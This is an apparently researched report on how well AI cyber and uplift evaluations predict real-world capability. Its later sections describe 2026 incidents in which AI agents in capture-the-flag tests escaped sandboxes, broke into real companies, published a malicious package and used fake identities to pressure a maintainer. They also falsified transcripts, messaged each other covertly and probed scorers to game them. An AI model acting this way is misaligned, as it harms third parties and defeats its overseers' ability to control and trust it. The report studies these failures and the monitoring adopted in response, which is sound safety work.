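When success is rare, an infinite uplift ratio is a useful sign only in large trials. The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people an entirely new capability. But if 6.6% of novices can complete a task unaided, as in Active Site's internet group, a group of ten novices without AI would contain no successes about half the time. A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite, even though some novices can complete the task without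 AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose choosing proxies by describing every task with 18 ratings. Some cover the thinking and knowledge a task requires, such as its complexity or how much chemistry it involves. Others cover the resources it needs and the risks it creates. A formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score, *S*. The researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

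They illustrate this with invented ratings for a harmless design task and a dangerous planning task, which give a similarity of 0.78. The probability that the harmless task is a valid proxy is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 0.75 + 1.59*S*,

which comes to 88%. The constants 0.75 and 1.59 are invented too, and the result depends heavily on them. With the same constants, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being a valid pair. Vaccaro and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration, so nobody should quote the 88% as evidence for a proxy.

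In this calculation, "valid" also requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, so uplift on one accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. The main proposal sets a much higher bar, an R² of 0.25.

In the example's ratings, the two tasks match closely in the knowledge and resources they require, but the dangerous one scores 0.8 for how far its effects could spread and the harmless one scores 0.2. Better data wouldn't remove this gap, because any safe proxy has to differ from the real task in this way. If people behave differently when the work is dangerous, for example because they have to hide it, two tasks could have a high similarity score and still differ in the way that matters most.

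The method also requires researchers to measure uplift on the target tasks, which they can't do for an actual weapon. They could calibrate the method on pairs of safe tasks, such as a written exam and the laboratory work it is supposed to predict. Active Site's trial and Zhang and colleagues' study nearly form such a pair, but they used different participants and different tasks. Giving the same people both kinds of test would show much more directly how well exam results predict laboratory performance.

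## Whether scores carry over to real software and networks

Cybersecurity researchers, unlike biologists, can often safely give the same tool both a proxy task and the real one, then compare the results. The earliest such comparisons come from research on automated bug-finding, before it used language models.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

A *fuzzer* is a program that looks for bugs in other programs by feeding them huge numbers of altered inputs and noting which ones cause a crash. To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know, but well-documented natural bugs are scarce. In 2016 researchers introduced LAVA, a tool that automatically plants artificial bugs in real programs.

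LAVA runs a program on a sample input and tracks where each piece of the input goes. It looks for pieces that the program reads but barely uses, then adds code that makes the program crash if such a piece matches a particular number. Finally, it checks that the right input triggers the bug and that ordinary inputs don't. As with the online retailer's dummy record, the people who planted the bug can tell at once whether someone has found it.

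In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues checked whether success on planted bugs predicts success on natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 publicly documented natural bugs. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the natural ones.

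The planted bugs were probably easier to find because LAVA usually plants bugs in code that runs while the program processes the sample input, and fuzzers reach that code early. Natural bugs can be anywhere, including in code that rarely runs.

The experiment may exaggerate the gap. LAVA's bugs crash the program, but a natural bug may corrupt data without a crash, and Bundt and colleagues left out the extra checks that detect such errors. The natural bugs had also survived the developers' own testing, which tends to remove the easy ones. These two factors still seem unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 50.

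Fuzzers can also do well on planted bugs for reasons that have little to do with finding natural ones. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs without help. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in the target program's code, it found 655. The number that triggers a simple planted bug has to be somewhere in the code, so the list contained most of the numbers AFL needed. A later version of LAVA triggered bugs with an equation involving three pieces of the input instead, but some fuzzers set two of them to 0 or 1, which reduced the equation to a simple match.

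In this experiment, the fuzzers' absolute scores clearly didn't carry over from planted bugs to natural ones. The results don't show whether the rankings carry over, because all eight fuzzers scored zero on the natural bugs.

### Code coverage as a proxy for bugs

Researchers also compare fuzzers by *code coverage*, which is how much of a program's code a fuzzer runs. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, and coverage is much easier to measure than bugs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and got 341,595 bug reports. After removing duplicates, first with software and then by hand, they had 235 separate bugs.

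Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated, but they often ranked fuzzers differently. Among pairs of fuzzers that differed clearly on both measures, one fuzzer had higher coverage while the other found more bugs on 10–15% of the programs. Both results can hold because higher coverage can go with more bugs on average without the two measures putting fuzzers in the same order.

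In July 2026, *In Bugs We Trust?*, by Madadi, Lee, Böhme and colleagues, revised the interpretation. The team suspected that the bug counts themselves were unreliable. To check, they randomly split the test programs into two equal groups, ranked the fuzzers separately on each group, and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning an identical order. They repeated this for thousands of splits of two collections, FuzzBench and Magma. FuzzBench is a Google platform where the bugs occur naturally. Magma's designers put known real bugs back into newer versions of programs.

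| Rank on one half | Rank on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs found | Bugs found | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs found | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on half of the programs predicted their bug-finding on the other half better than their bug-finding on the first half did. Natural bugs are so rare that finding one more can move a fuzzer up several places in the ranking. When each group contained only one program, the two bug rankings agreed at 0.07, close to chance.

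A good proxy can seem to fail when it is checked against a rare outcome. Suppose researchers ranked 16 retailers by their penetration test results and then waited five years to see which ones lost customer data. If only two did, a ranking by data loss would mostly reflect luck, and even an excellent test could match it poorly. A weak match between a test and real harm is therefore poor evidence against the test unless there are many cases of harm.

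Coverage, the amount of code a fuzzer has run, predicts moderately well how fuzzers rank at finding bugs, at least among the eight or nine in each collection, several of which are variants of AFL. But you can't infer from it how many bugs a fuzzer has missed.

### Planted and real flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems on both planted and unknown flaws. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on past real ones, so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training. Eight of the challenges had no planted flaws and were included only so that the systems could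 look for unknown ones.

The figures for the semifinal come from DARPA (2024) and those for the final from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which also gives the semifinal percentages.

| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

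The systems found more planted flaws and more real flaws in the second round than in the first, as you would expect if planted flaws measured a real skill. But the comparison covers only two contests, with different teams, budgets and software. The systems found 18 real flaws, but nobody knows how many the 54 million lines of code contained, so their success rate on real flaws is unknown. If there were 20, the systems did about as well on real flaws as on planted ones, and if there were 2,000, they did far worse.

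The final scores were a poor measure of skill at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between teams came from how reliably their systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Partway through, Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, stopped scoring much, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team lost most of its points for repairs because the code that submitted the repairs had a fault. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system, so they had no obvious reason to play down its technical lead.

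Rewarding reliability is reasonable for a system that has to work unattended, but most people would not read the ranking as a measure of reliability. Lacrosse finished last with 9.6 points after its main machine ran out of memory, yet DARPA reports that every team found at least one real flaw.

By March 2026, the finalists' systems had found 83 flaws outside the contest, in more than 30 projects including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The teams first had to adapt the systems to look for real flaws instead of ones DARPA had planted, write reports for people instead of scoring software, and handle a wider range of inputs. The skill therefore carried over after more engineering work. A count for each team would show whether the contest's ranking carried over too, although the counts would also depend on which projects each team chose to examine.

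### Turning real flaws into attacks

Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. A bug that crashes a program may be useless to an attacker, or it may let the attacker take control of the machine, and it often takes an expert to tell which. *CyberGym* (2025) tested the earlier part of an attack, with 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in 188 software projects. The agent received a description of a flaw and had to produce an input that triggered it.

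*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are all based on real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 in the Chrome browser's V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to produce the attack.

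Success still depends on a flag, but Wang and colleagues improved on the usual design in two ways. The computer generates a new flag for each target and stores it where the agent can get it only by running code it has no permission to run. That prevents the agent from remembering the flag or coming across it in an open file. Another AI agent then reads the log to check that the attack used the flaw in the task. (The design doesn't stop a model from looking for answers elsewhere. OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally in July 2026 when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts.)

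Wang and colleagues first tested the models with standard defences off, then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks the models had completed. One defence moves a program's data to unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker can't know where to find it.

| Model | Flags captured | Used the given flaw | Still worked with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
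| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The models captured many flags by attacking a different flaw from the one in the task. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. In a few, it dismissed the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Developers deciding how urgently to repair a flaw need to know how well a model exploits that particular flaw, and a measure of this rightly excludes flags captured through other flaws. But attackers can use any flaw, so the count of all captured flags is arguably the better guide to danger, except where a model used an already published attack.

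The models succeeded much less often once the defences were on. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successful attacks, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. The scores without defences overestimated what these three models could do to well-protected software by a factor of between three and 18. The top three stayed in the same order, and the other four tied at zero.

That order depends on the target, however, as GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel by 22 tasks to 12 with defences off and by eight to three with them on. The comparison is also not entirely even, because Anthropic helped to run the tests of Mythos Preview, the model received extra instructions, and only a Claude-based judge checked its results. In a trial against human experts, that judge made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times accepting an attack that had used the wrong flaw. Errors at that rate would be too few to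 explain Mythos Preview's lead of 37 tasks.

The scores could also understate what the models can do. Each model had one attempt per task, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still solving new tasks near the end. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The results date from May 2026, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

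BountyBench (2025) measures in dollars the results of attacking and defending real systems, though it has only 40 tasks by Wang and colleagues' count. Dollar values distinguish a trivial flaw from a disastrous one, which a count of flags can't do. They are still estimates of what a flaw is worth, not records of what anyone lost.

### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between a test score and work on a real network, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. Everyone started with an ordinary student's access.

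The researchers had built their own agent program, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work in parallel. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for everything else. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for the damage it could do.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second among the 15 people and agents that found anything. It reported 11 flaws, nine of which were real. The GPT-5 version also reported 11, but only six were real, and it came seventh. Eight of the ten professionals reported no false findings. In one false finding, ARTEMIS tried a default password and mistook being sent back to the login page for a successful login.

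The relative weight given to difficulty and damage was a matter of judgement. If the score had counted only potential damage, a different professional would have come first, but the mixed version of ARTEMIS would still have come second.

Three of the agents also have scores on Cybench, the set of contest puzzles.

| Agent program and model | Cybench | Points on the live network | Place out of 15 |
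|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 7th |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 15th |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 14th |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored about the same on Cybench when both used GPT-5, but on the live network ARTEMIS earned nearly three times as many points. This is probably because ARTEMIS could keep working for longer. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept notes, summarised its progress and worked through the full ten hours that counted. Notes, summaries and long runs are of little help in a puzzle on a single machine.

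Ranking the models by their puzzle scores may also have put them in the wrong order. With CyAgent, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly worse on the network. With ARTEMIS, the version that relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than the one that used only GPT-5, though its supervisors included several other models. These are single runs of a few agents, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests. The comparison shows that two agents with almost equal puzzle scores can perform very differently on a real network, but it doesn't show how often that happens or that puzzle scores are useless for ranking.

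ARTEMIS was weaker at noticing flaws than at exploiting them. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. ExploitGym tells the agent about the flaw at the start, so if newer models have the same weakness, a high score would overstate what they could do on an unfamiliar network. The flaws in the two studies are quite different, though, so this is only a reason for caution.

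Some differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals came from how well they could use web pages, not from hacking skill in the usual sense. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS had trouble using. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals exploited, because their browsers refused to open its outdated web page and they gave up. Obstacles like these, which hurt ARTEMIS in the first case and helped it in the second, are rare in contest puzzles.

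The test's machines were realistic, but its defences were not, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. As with AISI's Zero Energy network, the results therefore can't show whether an agent would have gone unnoticed. The professionals also had less time than in most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks.

### From test scores to recorded attacks

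Lin and colleagues also compare benchmark scores with what criminals and governments have done with AI. In late 2025, leading models scored around 50% or less on Cybench, CVE-Bench and BountyBench's task of detecting flaws. Yet Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models in August 2025, and another in November on what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of attacking real systems.

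The benchmarks must have left out things that make real attacks easier, as well as things that make them harder. If they had left out only the difficulties, models would have done worse in real attacks than their scores suggested. Instead, attackers were succeeding with models that failed half the puzzles.

Lin and colleagues name several of these themselves. Most breaches involve stolen passwords, badly configured systems, deceptive emails or outdated software. A model that can't solve a cryptography puzzle may still be able to help with those. Attackers can also pick the weakest of many targets, whereas a benchmark score averages across all its tasks, including ones an attacker would never choose. And when the model gets stuck, an attacker can take over.

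The university test suggests how much weak defences and scale could matter. The university scanned its machines for flaws every month and had strict rules about updates, yet each of the ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave them control of a system. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, against roughly $60 for a professional, and ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once. A criminal who could afford one expert for a week could run such a program against several companies.

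None of this establishes what caused the harm in the recorded cases. To separate a model's skill from the attackers' persistence or the victims' carelessness, investigators would need to know which steps the model performed, how often it failed, and whether the attackers could have managed without it. They would also need to know about unsuccessful attacks, but AI companies can report only the misuse they detect, so nobody can calculate how often attackers succeed with a given model.

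Two reports about one company's models are therefore too few to show whether models with higher scores cause more harm, or what success rate a given score corresponds to. But they do weaken the common inference that a model that fails many puzzles is useless to attackers. A developer could not safely have concluded this about a model that failed half the puzzles in 2025, because the puzzles weren't steps that every attacker had to take.

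A model's refusals may not carry over from one setting to another either. Claude Code and MAPTA, two other agent programs in the university test, refused to take part, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each program instructs its models. Separate filters seem to be harder to get around by accident. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on and used their ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym attack, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tool. However, the researchers weren't trying to defeat the filters, which a criminal would do.

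## When AI agents pursued the flag outside the exercise

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people while trying to capture flags in cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. All three testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

### OpenAI: tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, but some got out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained login details, private code and some internal data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI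 found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI has since found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved. These tasks may still be solvable, but they seem to have caused most of the misbehavior. The agents were supposed to work alone, yet they found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were from the unsolved group. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

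METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside researchers found in the records OpenAI let them examine. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI concluded that the agents attacked because they wanted to find the solutions online, but METR says they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of first making contact, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task (Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says four hours in a summary with the same title). But they had also read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they expected the scorer to reject their flags. On METR's account, they attacked a real company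 partly to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI hadn't implemented.

METR's explanation is more convincing for agents that already had their flags, since they had little reason to steal answers. But the review had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report.

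The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Evaluators who read logs to check how an agent got its flag need a record that the agent can't alter.

### Anthropic: no limit on where to look

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the review had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had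 left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

In one exercise, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the intended target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, and in at least one it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The model was trying to reach a fictional company that was supposed to install a package with the same name. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

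In the third incident, an internal research model's target automatically shut down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. During the run, it tried seven more times, and it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four.

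### AISI: internet access by design

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In late July it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept the code. The Record reports that the maintainers had no connection to the test. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

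Some of the task instructions mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The mistake doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also saw some in runs with correct instructions.

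### What a human tester would have had

A flag check rewards any route to the flag, so something else has to rule out the unacceptable ones. For penetration testers, the scope and the rules of engagement do this. A professional would have worked from a list of addresses that the customer owned. Opus 4.7 had a fictional company's name but no such list, and it assumed that a real company with a similar name was part of the exercise.

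Rules of engagement also include a contact for testers to call when something breaks. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 both lost their targets and had no working way to report it. Anthropic later reran the research model's case with a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns every time it was restarted from the point where it lost its target. When it was restarted from a later point, where it was already considering whether the internet around it was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.

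A missing scope is more dangerous when the task is unsolvable. A human tester who finds no way in can report that and still get paid. A flag check gives an agent no credit for correctly concluding that a task has no solution, so the agent can score only by a route the designers didn't intend.

This matters even more during training, when success changes how a model behaves later. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a website that offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Milner and colleagues had worried that rewarding unchecked flags would teach models to look for shortcuts, and OpenAI's records suggest something similar happened.

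It is less clear how much a written scope would have helped. Anthropic thought in July that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. It later inserted reminders of the scope into the Mythos 5 transcript shortly before harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% when it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder.

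The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence about scope at the start might have had little influence by the end. But the model in this experiment had already begun its attack, and stating the scope at the start might have kept it from beginning. OpenAI's early results are more encouraging. Attacks on out-of-scope systems fell by more than 99% when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and agent software from its coding product, which encourage models to stay within bounds.

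Stating a scope doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within it. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The models had been misinformed about the internet, so they could, "arguably reasonably", mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped without being told to.

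By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now saw two faults in the models themselves, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and *recklessness* (being willing to continue the task even when this could cause harm).

The evidence for bias came partly from a test in which Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its own run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, its written reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the question directly in the test but relied on unprompted comments from the run. A lack of comments doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the model had described 72%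 of the outputs as part of a simulation during the run.

Anthropic also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, correcting that belief should have made the attack less frequent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

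Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to engage with the company's site. More evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

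The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of progress. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Comparing models in the same setting also suggests that the tests' design wasn't the only cause. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The instructions varied between runs, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is hard to attribute so large a difference to them alone.

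Anthropic says one likely contributor was that it left out of Mythos 5's training some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. It did so partly because it feared the tasks would make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. A version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

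The July explanation can still be right about how to prevent the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one partner built all four exercises, and describes the incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures. Closing the internet connection would have protected the outside organisations whatever the models did, but Anthropic would not have learned how its models behave when such a connection is open.

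### Real break-ins that scored nothing

The incidents are unusually direct evidence that hacking skill transfers from exercises to real systems. Claude's attacks succeeded with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which supports Lin and colleagues' argument that a model can be dangerous without solving hard puzzles. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, used previously unknown flaws to attack a company that runs a large online service.

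The incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Anthropic's 141,006 runs weren't attempts on real systems and the number of organisations the agents probed without getting in is unknown. The agents also didn't choose their targets at random.

Unlike most tests, the incidents involved real defenders who didn't know a test was taking place. Their record was mixed. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. In AISI's case, people stopped the worst attempt, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

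Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another malicious package, and Opus 4.6 used up its computing budget. Neither had captured its flag, so a flag check would have given both the same score as a model that did nothing. A developer making an inability argument could have counted these runs as evidence that the models couldn't break into a network. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could have received full marks without completing their tasks, because the scorer would apparently have accepted the flags they had worked out.

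Even a perfect test of a model's skill would not show how it behaves when it has an opportunity to cause harm. Alignment evaluations address that question by testing whether models will misbehave, as AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains. The exercises were capability evaluations, and their operators learned about the models' behaviour only from logs and security alerts. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

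### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to find out how its other models would behave. A model could reach the flag only by going outside the stated scope, and an AI system simulated the surrounding internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

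| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 did worst in the simulation, which fits what happened in AISI's test. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than several older models. Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest rates, although it had attacked a real company in four runs. A low rate in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well on the real internet.

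Anthropic has its own doubts about the figures, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Some of the supposedly human messages, for example, were written by an AI and may have read that way. A model that acts on a correct judgement that it is in a simulation is less worrying than one that would wrongly conclude the same on the real internet, but the simulation can't show which kind a model is. Anthropic still considers the behaviour concerning, since a model that treats harm as acceptable in a simulation may one day be wrong about being in one.

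The percentages also depend on the AI system that ran the simulation, which tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic expects this made the rates higher than a fixed test would have. It doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, not even Mythos 5. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit faulty scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding shortcuts in training contributed to the real attack, though Anthropic tested only Claude models.

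### Safer tests and what they leave out

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It has since added monitors that halt a run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they test unreleased models without safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a flag exercise that cannot be solved within its scope.

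OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from the live internet and gives some of them stored copies of web pages instead. It also uses AI to monitor models' written reasoning, and estimates that this system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

AISI used to give agents internet access by default in tests like this one, and now requires a specific justification for it. It is also introducing live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

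These precautions make the tests less like real attacks. Criminals can download tools, look up documentation and write to a company's employees, and an offline model can't. But, as in AISI's Zero Energy test, an offline agent also can't look up a published solution. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile when testing whether a model can break into a network. It is less worthwhile when testing whether a model would deceive real people, because AISI would not have learned that Mythos 5 would do so if it had kept the model offline.

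Outside testing may also have become harder to arrange. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But it signed an agreement giving METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. AISI has said it intends to have METR review its incident too. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

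In October, Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis of the AISI incident. Both found that newer models showed far less of this behaviour than Mythos 5, XenoSpectrum reports, but they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. METR (2026) had warned in March, before any of the incidents became public, that such recognition might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

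A model that suspects it is in a test can behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's simulation, models seemed more willing to cause harm when they thought nothing was real. AISI worries that models behave better when they think someone is assessing them. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the suspicion by assuming that real behaviour would always be worse, or always better, than the score.
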